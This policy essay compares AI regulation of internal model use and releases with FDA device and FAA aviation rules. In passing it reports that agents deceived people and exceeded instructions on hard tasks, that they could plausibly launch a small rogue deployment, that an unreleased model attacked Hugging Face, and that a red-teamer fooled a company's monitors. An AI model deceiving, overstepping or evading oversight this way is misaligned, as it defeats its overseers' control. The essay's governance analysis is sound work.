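A joint statement by Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) gives a clear example. On 5 December the companies announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies don't consider the flaws an immediate threat to the public, but they told the US government promptly, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They also now plan to move their own systems to newer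 encryption, which the flaws don't affect, in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now.

A leaked description of the methods could help an attacker who had never used either model. No release report was due, because neither company had deployed the models. But the companies found the flaws because they test for this ability before release, which gives defenders time to act. The episode therefore supports requiring companies to secure and report dangerous results whenever they find them, but it is a poor argument against testing before release. The companies evidently don't regard internal use as harmless, since they are also adding safeguards to keep their internal models from helping to develop new attacks.

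Most internal use is more ordinary. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that AI generates about 90% of the company's internal code and that Claude plays an active role in designing the next Claude, according to Kwon and Casper. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that AI agents did significant engineering work at the leading companies in early 2026. When results were easy to check, the agents completed projects that would take human experts days or weeks, but they were much weaker at strategic judgement and stealth. METR estimated that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, AP (2026) reported in November.

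OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it publicly in 2023. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) predicted that companies would increasingly keep their best models to themselves, perhaps permanently, to deny rivals any benefit from them. There is little sign of this so far. METR found that in early 2026 the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones (cited in Pistillo, 2025, *Internal deployment in the AI Act*). That figure isn't directly comparable with GPT-4's six months, and a shorter lead can still be large if development has sped up. If development is twice as fast, a company makes as much progress in two months as it used to make in four.

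The best outside evidence on internal risk comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and private information on how staff used and monitored them. METR asked whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not to make it robust against a company's serious efforts to shut it down. It expected that robustness to increase substantially within months.

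OpenAI has admitted it could have reacted sooner to prevent the July attack on Hugging Face by its unreleased models, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

An internal copy of a model can be more dangerous than the public version. Researchers often work with "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, including harmful ones. An internal agent may have permission to read the company's code, change it and start training runs. Stix and colleagues add that companies have less commercial reason to invest in the safety of a tool that customers never see. In 2025 they had no public evidence of internal agents' permissions, so part of their argument was conjecture.

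They worry most that a model might secretly pursue its own goals while helping to build its successor, or that a company might gain enough power from rapid internal progress to disrupt democratic institutions before anyone noticed. METR's evidence concerns only the danger from models. It found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to get the work done, but outside artificial scenarios, it knew of none that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power.

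### What the state laws require

Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts and found that most used "deploy" loosely enough to cover internal use. Under the three state laws, a model counts as deployed only when a third party is given access to it, but the laws deal with internal use separately.

Two items in SB 53's list of framework topics, which AGORA reproduces, concern internal use. Under item (a)(4), a large developer must describe how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". Under item (a)(10), the developer must also describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

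Kwon and Casper criticise the law for not defining "extensively". The term could refer to the hours of use, the number of staff or how far the company relies on the results. A company could therefore describe a model as still being tested while hundreds of engineers write code with it. The gap is real but smaller than they suggest, because the word appears only in item (a)(4), and item (a)(10) applies to internal use of any extent.

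The quarterly summaries have more serious weaknesses. They cover "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the law doesn't specify what an assessment must involve. The Office of Emergency Services doesn't get the underlying test data and isn't required by the law to review the summaries. The law lets the state pass incident reports and employees' warnings to the Legislature, the Governor or the federal government, but that clause doesn't mention the summaries. If a company starts using a model internally about two months before releasing it to the public, both events could fall between one summary and the next.

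New York and Illinois have equivalent provisions. Kwon and Casper point out that New York's act covers only models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state. A public chatbot meets that condition, but a model that staff use only in California might not. They also found no equivalent in New York of California's whistleblower rules, which require large developers to give certain employees an anonymous channel and monthly updates on any investigation. Whistleblowers matter more for internal use because customers and journalists can't see it. Illinois's audits could help, because an auditor could check whether a company kept the promises in its framework about internal use.

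These framework and summary duties apply only to large developers. The revenue threshold makes sense for companies that sell their models but not for one that sells nothing. Safe Superintelligence, a lab founded in 2024, announced that it had "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". If such a lab trained a frontier model and kept it in-house, it would have to report critical safety incidents to California, but it would owe no framework, summaries or transparency report.

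The proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require every covered developer to hand over code, training data and weights on request, but its ban doesn't cover internal use. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem, since officials can't request material from a company unless they know it has a covered system. This hardly matters for OpenAI or Anthropic, whose models are well known, but it could matter for a lab that works in secret.

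### Whether the EU AI Act covers internal use

Pistillo calls this an open question but concludes that the Act probably covers most internal use in the Union.

The argument depends on the difference between a model and a system, which combines a model with the software and tools that let it act. The Act applies to companies that put a system "into service", including for their "own use in the Union". For general-purpose models, it mentions only placing them on the market. But under Recital 97, part of the Act's preamble, a model counts as placed on the market once the provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service.

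Suppose an American lab gives engineers in its Paris office a coding agent built on an unreleased model. On Pistillo's reading, the lab has put a system into service in France and so placed the model on the market, which gives the lab a provider's duties. If the agent ran only in California but the Paris staff used its output, the Act's rules for systems might still apply.

The same recital contains an exception that Pistillo mentions only in a footnote. The duties for models don't apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes, provided these aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. The lab would argue that its coding agent qualifies. The Commission could reply that the agent is essential to a product, because the lab couldn't easily produce its next model without it. That reply is much stronger for a company where AI writes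 90% of the code than for one where AI only summarises meetings.

The Act also exempts models and systems that companies develop and use solely for scientific research. Pistillo considers this exemption narrow, because the preamble distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research. Pistillo draws the boundary by analogy with EU chemicals law, which limits scientific research to controlled conditions and less than one tonne of a substance a year. Under this approach, training a small, deliberately deceptive model to study deception would be exempt, but using a flagship model to speed up the training of the next one would not. As Pistillo acknowledges, the test of scale is doubtful, because the Large Hadron Collider is enormous but is used for pure science.

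A separate exemption covers research, testing and development before a model or system enters service. Pistillo reads it as ending when internal use begins, but a lab could argue that its engineers are still testing an agent when they write code with it.

Kwon and Casper adopt Pistillo's reading and cite him for it, so they don't provide independent support. They write that for purely internal models the AI Office mainly receives the company's general framework, because the detailed Model Report is due only on placement. But if internal use counts as placement under Recital 97, the Model Report should be due for those models too.

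After launch, the AI Office should learn something about earlier internal use, because the Code of Practice requires the Model Report to describe how the company has used the model, including to develop other models. A company could avoid the dispute before launch by keeping unreleased models and their output away from its European staff, but that would do little for safety.

### The case for leaving internal use alone

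Developers can reasonably reply that employees are few compared with the users of a public chatbot, and that the company knows who they are and can withdraw their access at once. The company also needs to use a model to discover the model's faults.

This reply is less convincing when many of the "users" are AI agents. Stix and colleagues warn that agents could produce code faster than people can review it. METR also describes an experiment in which one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could have read the researcher's notes, much as they read a model's written reasoning. Monitoring written reasoning probably works against current models, which need to write out their reasoning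 on hard tasks, but it could fail against a model that doesn't need to.

Secrecy is a stronger argument, because a detailed report could help rivals, thieves or attackers. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose where they depended on redacted material. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought these models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A disagreement like this is worth publishing even if the evidence has to stay confidential.

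Companies' need for secrecy justifies confidential reporting, not an exemption for internal use. Kwon and Casper note that banking, nuclear and pharmaceutical regulators already handle sensitive company information. Stix and colleagues propose that companies write a system card before internal deployment and share it with cleared staff and the relevant government agencies. They also propose limiting access according to need and setting up an internal board to oversee such decisions.

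The hardest problem is drawing a line between research and use. An agent that helps build its successor is both doing real work and taking part in an experiment. Kwon and Casper suggest looking at whether the company relies on the system's work, whether the system can reach sensitive infrastructure and whether it runs with reduced safeguards. A regulator would have to trust the company's answers on these points. Alternatively, a duty could begin once the company had used a set amount of computing power to run the model. That is easier to verify but tracks risk less closely, since an afternoon of hacking could pose more risk than a month of routine coding.

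Regular assessments of the whole company avoid the need to draw this line. METR designed its pilot to be repeated periodically, whatever the companies release, and considers this much more promising for misalignment risks than assessing a single model at launch. METR is judging its own method, but its reasoning is sound because internal agents can cause harm between launches. The pilot also showed the limits of a voluntary arrangement. Companies could leave without anyone being told, and METR admits that it sometimes held back unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. A law could prohibit companies from leaving. It could also impose a waiting period before internal use, though that would again require defining when use begins.

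### Which step is the release?

Companies often offer a model to outsiders in stages. The table shows how the laws seem to treat each stage if the model doesn't change.

| Who gets access | US state laws | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | not a release | disputed |
| Outside testers | not a release if evaluation is the main purpose | probably not a placement |
| Partners, for their own work | release | placement, if the supply is in the Union |
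| Users of a "preview" | release, unless partners had it earlier | placement, unless an earlier stage counted |
| Everyone, through a hosted service | no new report | no new placement |
| Everyone, through published weights | no new report | no new placement, but perhaps an updated Model Report |

The main report is due at the first stage that counts as a release. This can give outsiders an early warning, but the developer may have no new duties when access grows from 50 companies to millions of people.

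Labels such as "experimental" have added to the confusion over when a model counts as released. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called experimental, to subscribers and software developers on 25 March 2025 and to free users within days, but published no model card until 16 April. General availability came on 17 June, so a card due then would have arrived twelve weeks after people started using the model.

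SB 53 was not yet law, and it has no exception for experimental releases. If it had been in force, Google might have relied on the exception for evaluation, because companies learn from how people use an early version. That argument would be weak for a chatbot open to everyone, since most people use it for their own purposes and not to evaluate it.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a similar label but much tighter access. In April 2026 Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, mainly to find and fix software flaws. Anthropic published a system card even though the public couldn't use the model. SB 53 required a report whatever Anthropic called the release, because the selected organisations were third parties using the model for real work. The public could read about a powerful model before it became widely available, which is what a release trigger should achieve.

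Anthropic's researchers kept using the model after that launch. The company's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes how they used it to find better attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. The launch report could not have included these results because they came later.

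A developer can also release a model's abilities in stages. OpenAI announced on 1 September that it would soon release its Astra model broadly but would at first limit the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Giving more people those abilities could be riskier than the broad release. But if OpenAI did this only by loosening a filter, the state laws might not require a new report.

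### Publishing the weights

The Chinese lab Moonshot offered its Kimi K3.1 Pro model to users on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November. If SB 53 applied to that launch, a report would have been due in October. Publishing the weights would have required nothing more, provided the model was the same, even though only that step was irreversible.

Published weights are files that anyone can download, copy and run offline on suitable hardware. The developer can delete the original download but not the copies, and it can't know how many exist. The developer's own filters don't come with the files, and users can cheaply train away the model's refusals. A licence may forbid this, but the developer must find the person responsible before it can enforce the licence. If someone discovers a dangerous ability a year later, releasing a corrected version won't stop people from using the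 old one.

Open weights also have advantages, since outside researchers can study the model directly and a company can't silently update a copy that someone runs on their own machine. But the developer has to judge the risks before releasing the weights, and testing the hosted service isn't enough. The developer also needs to test the model without filters and after the kind of retraining a hostile user might attempt. Twelve days of hosted use may reveal some faults, but probably not what people could do with the weights after months of work.

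When a developer publishes a model's weights, the EU Code could require an updated Model Report, and US states could treat the publication as a separate release with its own report. The release trigger suits this step better than any other, because publication is visible, has a clear date and can't be undone.

Thieves can obtain a model's weights before its release. Kwon and Casper argue that powerful internal models are attractive targets, and that competition discourages companies from taking slow and expensive precautions, such as working on machines cut off from the internet. Item (a)(7) of SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to cover how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer or modification by both insiders and outsiders.

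## How medical device law handles changes and monitors products in use

Companies that make medical devices also change their products after launch, and regulators have spent decades deciding which changes matter. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most higher-risk devices before sale, requires a new application for important changes, and imposes further duties on the maker while the device is in use. Since December 2022, the law has also expressly allowed the FDA to approve some changes before the maker makes them.

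### Risk classes and routes to market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk.

| Class | Examples | Usual route to market |
|---|---|---|
| I (lowest risk) | bandages, tongue depressors | no application |
| II | infusion pumps, most software that reads scans | 510(k), or De Novo for a new type of device |
| III (highest risk) | pacemakers, heart valves | premarket approval |

The classes don't match the routes exactly. Some Class II devices need no application either, according to *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*.

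Under the 510(k) route, named after a section of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the maker has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a similar device already legally on sale. If there is no predicate and the risk is low or moderate, the maker can file a De Novo request, which requires evidence that the new device is safe and effective in its own right. Premarket approval is the most demanding route and usually requires clinical studies. The FDA Law Blog analysed the agency's list of AI devices in *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* and found that 1,195 of the 1,247 devices (96%) had come through 510(k).

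*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* argues that the 510(k) route passes gaps in evidence down a chain of devices, because each new device only has to match an older one. The EU Code's "similarly safe or safer" exemption could produce a similar chain of reference models. But even under 510(k), the maker has to wait for the FDA's decision before it can sell the device. Neither the American state laws nor the EU Code requires a developer to wait for a regulator's decision before releasing a model.

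### When a change needs a new application

The maker of a 510(k) device must apply again before it makes a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", or a major change to the intended use. The rule for devices with premarket approval is broader and covers any change that affects safety or effectiveness, with some exceptions.

The maker initially decides whether a change meets this test, as a developer does under California's SB 53, but the FDA has narrowed the maker's discretion. Under its 2017 guidance on software changes, a maker generally doesn't need to apply if a change only strengthens cybersecurity or restores the device to its cleared specification. It generally does if the change creates a new risk of significant harm or significantly affects clinical performance. The maker should compare the changed device with the most recently cleared version,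 so small changes made since then count together. SB 53 doesn't specify which earlier version of a model a developer should use for comparison.

The FDA's quality rules require a device maker to review, approve and document even changes that need no application, and inspectors can ask for the file. A maker that wrongly skips an application is selling an "adulterated" and "misbranded" device, which the FDA can have seized. SB 53 doesn't require a developer to record updates it considers too small to report.

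### Approving changes in advance

A company that retrains an AI device several times a year could spend much of its time on FDA applications. Congress addressed this in December 2022 by adding section 515C, titled *Predetermined change control plans for devices*, to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section lets a maker change a device without a new application if the change is consistent with a plan the FDA has approved or cleared.

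The agency set out what it expects in the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). The current version is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), from August of that year. The guidance isn't binding, but a maker must follow its own plan once the FDA has authorised it. A plan has three parts:

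- **Description of modifications.** The maker lists each planned change, how often it expects to make it, whether software will make it automatically, and whether it will apply to every device or only at some hospitals.
- **Modification protocol.** For each change, the maker explains how it will manage data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. It sets the pass marks in advance.
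- **Impact assessment.** The maker weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests will control the risks.

The FDA recommends that a plan for changing a device cover a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. It also recommends that the label disclose the plan and describe changes as the maker introduces them. Makers should consider when they would return devices to an earlier version. OpenAI had to make that decision within days when its April 2025 update made GPT-4o sycophantic.

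A plan can't cover changes to the device's intended use, and it can seldom cover changes to the patients or conditions the device is for. If a retrained model misses its pass marks, or the maker can't follow the protocol, the maker will probably need a new application. Changes to the plan itself usually need a fresh review first. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the August version includes a flowchart for deciding when a change still requires an application.

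One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is especially relevant to general-purpose AI. Software in an intensive care unit sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable, and its maker has a plan to retrain it to reduce false alarms. After retraining, the maker discovers that the model can also predict instability. The maker must apply again to add prediction to the device's stated uses, because the plan's protocol had no method for testing predictions.

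The maker needs the new application here because it wants to advertise the new ability. That rule works for a hospital alarm, since an unused ability does little harm. With a frontier model, the main danger may be an ability the developer never advertised, such as help with weapons or hacking.

### Retraining a lung-scan reader

Fibresolve, software from the Californian company Imvaria, is an example of a device with a change plan. It analyses CT scans for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a disease that scars the lungs, and returns either "Suggestive of IPF" or "Inconclusive". Lung specialists consider this result alongside the patient's other results before ordering invasive tests.

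No similar device existed, so Imvaria filed a De Novo request in June 2022, and the FDA authorised Fibresolve as a Class II device in 2024. Imvaria had tested it on 300 past patients, of whom 137 had the thin-slice scans the device is meant to read. The table gives results for those 137 and also includes version 2, which came later.

| | Patients with IPF flagged (of 40) | Other patients wrongly flagged (of 97) |
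|---|---|---|
| Panel of five experts | 8 | 5 |
| Fibresolve version 1 | 22 | 17 |
| Fibresolve version 2 | 23 | 15 |

The experts missed so many cases partly because they followed stricter diagnostic guidelines than doctors use now. The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve* describes other problems. The scans dated from 2005 to 2018 and might not represent those from modern equipment. The agency disagreed with Imvaria's main statistical measures, which compared sensitivity with one standard and specificity with another in a way that favoured the device. It considered the benefits highly uncertain.

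The FDA authorised Fibresolve anyway, because IPF is hard to diagnose and specialists would check each result. It also required Imvaria to do a follow-up study on modern scans and update the label with the results. This is a reasonable way to handle weak evidence, provided the company finishes the study.

The original authorisation summary mentions no change plan. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database shows that the agency received Imvaria's application for one on 30 June 2025. The FDA (2025) cleared it on 7 November, just over four months later. According to the clearance summary in Innolitics' *Fibresolve (with PCCP)*, Imvaria may change the model's architecture, add training data, and add inputs such as age, sex and lung function. The device must still use a CT scan, and its intended use stays the same.

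Imvaria's version 2 uses two of these permissions. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team, which includes Imvaria's chief executive, added a second model. This model analyzes the scan together with the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out. If any of that information is missing, the software reverts to version 1.

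The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients. Under the protocol, they had to show that version 2 was not worse by 10 percentage points or more. Its sensitivity (the share of IPF cases it flagged) was 3.6 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.2 points lower to 9.1 points higher. Its specificity (the share of other patients it correctly left unflagged) was 1.4 points higher. Version 2 therefore passed, and Imvaria didn't need to submit a new application. The paper acknowledges that the improvements were too small to distinguish from chance.

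The process worked as Congress intended, but the test was fairly lenient. Version 1 flagged 41% of the IPF cases among the 300 patients, so an update that lost 10 points would miss about a quarter of the cases Version 1 caught. The clearance summary also says each update is compared with "the prior version", which could let several small losses add up. However, every new version must also meet the original study's statistical endpoints, which limits the total loss.

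The FDA had disagreed with those endpoints. The new test also reused the old scans, although their age was one of the agency's reasons for ordering a follow-up study. Each time a company tests a new version on the same 300 patients, it learns a little more about what scores well on them, so later results become less trustworthy. Setting the test in advance stops a company from switching to an easier one after seeing the results, but any flaws in the first test then affect every later version.

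### Duties after sale

American device makers, importers and hospitals must report certain harms to the FDA, and doctors and patients can report them voluntarily, as *Device-related patient outcomes for coronary stents* explains. The reports go into a public database called MAUDE. A hospital has ten working days to report a death to the FDA and the maker, or a serious injury to the maker. The maker's deadlines depend on how urgent the problem is. The table compares them with those in the EU's Medical Device Regulation.

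| What the maker learns | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| A serious threat to public health | 5 working days, if the maker must act to prevent it | 2 days |
| A death | 30 days | 10 days |
| A serious injury | 30 days | 15 days, or 10 if the harm was unexpected |
| A malfunction that could seriously harm someone if it happened again | 30 days | 15 days |

The 30-day American deadlines are twice as long as the 15 days SB 53 allows for most critical safety incidents. But device makers must report many more kinds of event than AI developers do, including malfunctions that have hurt nobody.

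The FDA can also require studies after a device goes on sale. It can make a study a condition of premarket approval, and it can order surveillance of some Class II and III devices, such as those whose failure would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences. For the Fibresolve software, it wrote the follow-up requirement into the rules for that type of device, so a competitor with a similar product may face the same duty.

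A maker that repairs or withdraws a device to reduce a health risk must tell the FDA within ten working days of starting. The agency counts both as recalls, so a software patch can be a recall even if every hospital keeps the device. Makers begin most recalls themselves, but the FDA can order one if a device would probably cause serious harm or death.

European law puts more emphasis on regular review. Every maker must have a post-market surveillance plan that covers how it will collect complaints and other data, and which indicators and thresholds it will use to reassess the device's benefits and risks. Makers of moderate- and high-risk devices must also write periodic safety update reports, at least every two years for Class IIa and every year for Classes IIb and III. These reports must include sales figures and an estimate of how many people use the device. Makers must also notify authorities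 if minor incidents become significantly more frequent.

The EU is less flexible about updates. According to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, a significant change can require a new conformity assessment, and the cost often leads makers to freeze their AI models once they are on sale. Freezing a model is risky because its accuracy declines as patients, equipment and clinical practice change. The proposed reform would introduce change plans, which the AI Act already allows for high-risk systems. But many makers of innovative devices can't predict their changes when they apply, so the plans would help them less.

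### How well the system works

The FDA's list of AI devices had 1,614 entries after its 4 September 2026 update, 76% of them in radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). The Medical Futurist reported in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* that none of the devices used generative AI or a large language model. The FDA's long experience with AI is therefore almost entirely with narrow tools like Fibresolve.

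Change plans are still uncommon. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* examined 168 AI devices from 2024 and found plans for 28 (16.7%), more than half of them in radiology. The sample seems incomplete, since the FDA Law Blog counted 253 AI devices authorised that year. It also mostly predates the final guidance, so the share may have risen since.

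AI medical devices often go on sale with little clinical evidence. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found that makers had reported clinical performance studies for about half of AI devices at the time of authorisation. For a quarter, they said they had done none. Only 2% of the studies were randomised trials, which compare patients assigned by chance to different treatments.

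Two studies connect missing clinical evidence with later recalls. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* checked all the AI devices that the FDA had cleared against the agency's recall database in November 2024 and found 182 recall events involving 60 of 950 devices. About 43% of the events happened within a year of authorisation, and most involved devices with no reported clinical validation. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* found that missing clinical study information was among the factors most strongly associated with recall risk, although makers had formally withdrawn few devices.

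Neither study proves that better testing would have prevented the recalls, because companies that run clinical studies may differ in other ways. A low recall rate can also reflect poor monitoring, since makers that monitor their devices carefully will find more faults. Still, the early recalls suggest that the FDA's premarket review misses problems that appear quickly in use.

Reports of harm are less informative than recalls. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* linked 823 AI devices to just 943 adverse event reports between 2010 and 2023, and found much of the information in them missing or inaccurate. The devices may be very safe, or people may not be reporting the harm they cause, and MAUDE, the FDA's database of these reports, can't be used to tell which. It depends on people sending in reports, many of which contain little clinical detail. It also doesn't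 record how often devices are used, so researchers can't calculate a rate of harm. *Device and Patient-Related Complications of Renal Denervation for Uncontrolled Hypertension* lists the same problems for a treatment that doesn't involve AI.

Errors by AI devices can also be hard to trace to the device. If Fibresolve misses a case of IPF, the patient's doctor may blame the disease, an unclear scan or another doctor, and never think of the software. The FDA recognises this in its change plan guidance, where it asks makers how they will track diagnostic errors that don't meet the definition of an adverse event.

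Many reports also arrive late. Everhart and colleagues (2025), in *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers to the US Food and Drug Administration*, studied about 4.4 million manufacturers' reports across all device types from September 2019 to December 2022. Manufacturers sent 71% of them within the required 30 days of learning of the event, and 9% after more than six months. The delay couldn't be calculated for about 15% because dates were missing or invalid. Even with a clear deadline and decades of enforcement, this reporting duty produces incomplete data, so AI regulators shouldn't expect their newer incident rules to do better without audits.

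The FDA is trying to rely less on such reports. *From Bench to Bedside* describes draft guidance from 2025 that recommends plans for monitoring AI devices in use. This monitoring includes watching for data drift, which happens when the data a device receives start to differ from the data used to train it.

### The debate about an FDA for AI

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, made one of the fullest cases for copying the FDA in *Safe before sale* (2023). It proposed that developers of the most capable general-purpose models should have to prove the models are safe at approval gates, with oversight continuing after release. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) was more cautious about adopting the FDA's whole approach. It emphasized information more, because companies that need approval must produce evidence that would otherwise not exist.

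In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) doubt that approval rules would suit frontier AI if lawmakers applied them simply. Carpenter is a political scientist best known for a history of the FDA. They argue that regulators would struggle to define the product, that nobody can put reliable probabilities on some of the harms, that harm could spread well beyond the user, and that many companies share responsibility for one system. They don't reject approval altogether, but think governments should first learn from lighter rules and better tests.

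The Fibresolve case supports AI Now's argument. The FDA examined Imvaria's study and published its own assessment, so anyone can read its criticisms of the evidence. Under SB 53, the public gets only the developer's summary of its own tests. A government could require an independent assessment like the FDA's without requiring approval.

Defining the product is at least as serious a problem as Carpenter and Ezell suggest. In device law, a product's intended use determines whether it is a device at all, what the maker must prove, and which changes need a new application. A company that sells a general-purpose chatbot without claiming that it diagnoses disease usually stays outside device law, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms. If regulators instead required a frontier model to be "effective", the requirement would be unclear unless they specified the task.

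Legislators could replace intended use with a list of dangerous abilities, as the EU Code partly does. A retrained model that gained one of those abilities would then need a new assessment, whether or not the developer advertised the ability. This would fix the weakness in the FDA's hospital alarm example, but only for abilities that someone had thought to list and test.

Measuring error is also easier for a device. Imvaria could compare each answer with a diagnosis that specialists had confirmed, so 300 patients were enough for a rough estimate of accuracy. But 300 tests are too few to estimate the risk of rare disasters. A model that passes 300 independent tests could still have a true failure rate as high as about 1% (a standard approximation for the 95% upper limit is three divided by the number of tests). That rate might be acceptable for a diagnostic aid that a specialist checks, but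 not for a model that millions of people could ask for help with a weapon.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's emphasis on oversight after release partly addresses this, since use by millions of people reveals rarer failures than any test before launch can. But device monitoring relies on patients whom doctors can identify and follow. The victim of a cyberattack may never learn that an AI model helped the attacker, and the attacker won't report it.

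An AI developer that hosts its own model is better placed than a device maker to calculate the rates that MAUDE can't provide, because it can search its records for signs of misuse and knows how many requests it has handled. A regulator could require those rates in a regular report, as the EU does with device sales and user numbers. Privacy rules would limit what the developer could examine, and the method wouldn't work for open-weight models that people run on their own machines.

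The FDA's power to keep products off the market would be harder to transfer to AI than its reporting rules. Device makers have a strong reason to accept conditions such as Imvaria's follow-up study, because they have nothing to sell without authorisation. Refusing a launch would be costly for an AI developer, but the developer could still benefit from using the model internally. A regulator with the FDA's powers over sales would therefore have had no direct control over the unreleased OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face.

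## How aviation law certifies designs, approves changes and keeps aircraft safe in service

Unlike the FDA, which controls whether a company can sell a device, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) controls whether an aircraft can fly at all, even when its maker is flying it. Before Boeing can flight-test a new design, it needs an experimental certificate for the aircraft, which comes with operating limits. Aviation law therefore has no gap like the one AI law has for internal deployment.

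### Approvals for the design, the factory and each aircraft

A company that wants to sell a new airliner needs a type certificate, the FAA's approval of the design. It has to show through analysis, ground tests and flight tests that the design meets the agency's airworthiness standards. It also needs a production certificate, which covers its factories and quality controls. Each aircraft then gets its own airworthiness certificate if it matches the approved design and is in safe condition.

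An accident in January 2024 shows why the design and the factory need separate approvals. A panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight, about two months after Boeing delivered the aircraft. Factory workers had opened the panel during a repair and closed it without the four bolts that hold it in place. The approved design included the bolts, so the fault lay in production. The FAA grounded 171 similar aircraft the next day and later stopped Boeing from raising its production rate. xAI made a similar kind of mistake when it included an outdated instruction in Grok's system prompt.

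The maker still has duties after each of these approvals. A type certificate normally has no expiry date, but the FAA can suspend or revoke it. The maker must give owners maintenance instructions and make any changes to those instructions available. An aircraft's airworthiness certificate stays valid only while the owner maintains the aircraft as the rules require.

### How changes get approved

The US federal regulations in eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates* classify design changes as minor or major. A change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operation or anything else that affects airworthiness, and major otherwise. For a major change, the maker must send the FAA supporting data, show that the change meets the standards, and certify that it has complied. The maker can get a minor change approved under a method acceptable to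 the FAA before submitting any data.

Whether a change is minor or major therefore determines how much evidence the maker must provide. Even a minor change needs some form of approval, unlike a minor update under SB 53.

Aviation law tests some hazards separately, so a maker can't offset extra noise with a stronger wing. A change that may make an aircraft noisier is an "acoustical change", whether it is otherwise minor or major, and there are similar categories for emissions and fuel efficiency.

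Companies other than the maker can also change a design. A firm that converts passenger aircraft into freighters applies for a supplemental type certificate, which covers only its modification. The firm then has to report failures in the products it makes under that certificate, according to the text reprinted by ARSA (2023), a trade association for aircraft repair stations. In aviation, even a small firm making a small modification takes on duties for it, whereas the EU's test for modified AI models depends on how much computing power the modifier used.

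Standards become stricter over time, so the FAA also needs a rule on which standards a changed design must meet. Under section 21.101, the default is the standards in force when the maker applies for the change. There are three exceptions, which let the maker use older standards:

- The FAA finds that the change is not significant.
- The change doesn't affect the part of the aircraft in question.
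- Meeting the newer standard would be impractical, or would not contribute materially to safety.

A change is automatically significant if the aircraft no longer keeps its general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind its certification no longer hold. In other cases, the FAA must consider the change "in context with all previous relevant design changes", which addresses the problem of small updates adding up.

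The FAA adopted this approach because makers were designing fewer new aircraft and repeatedly changing old ones, according to *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2000). The FAA later replaced the words "changed product" with "change and areas affected by the change", and explained in *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013) that it had never intended makers to recertify the entire product. Parts that a change doesn't affect can therefore stay certified under decades-old standards.

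For the most extensive changes, the maker must get a new type certificate. Under eCFR's *Changes requiring a new type certificate*, this applies when the FAA, rather than the maker, finds that a change would require a "substantially complete investigation" of the design.

### Duties while aircraft are in service

A maker must tell the FAA if its product fails in one of the ways listed in section 21.3, such as a fire caused by a system failure or a fault that interferes with normal control of the aircraft. According to a second training sheet from ARSA (2023), the maker has 24 hours from when it "has determined" that the failure occurred, so a slow internal investigation can delay the report. The "reasonable belief" wording in New York's AI law makes such a delay harder.

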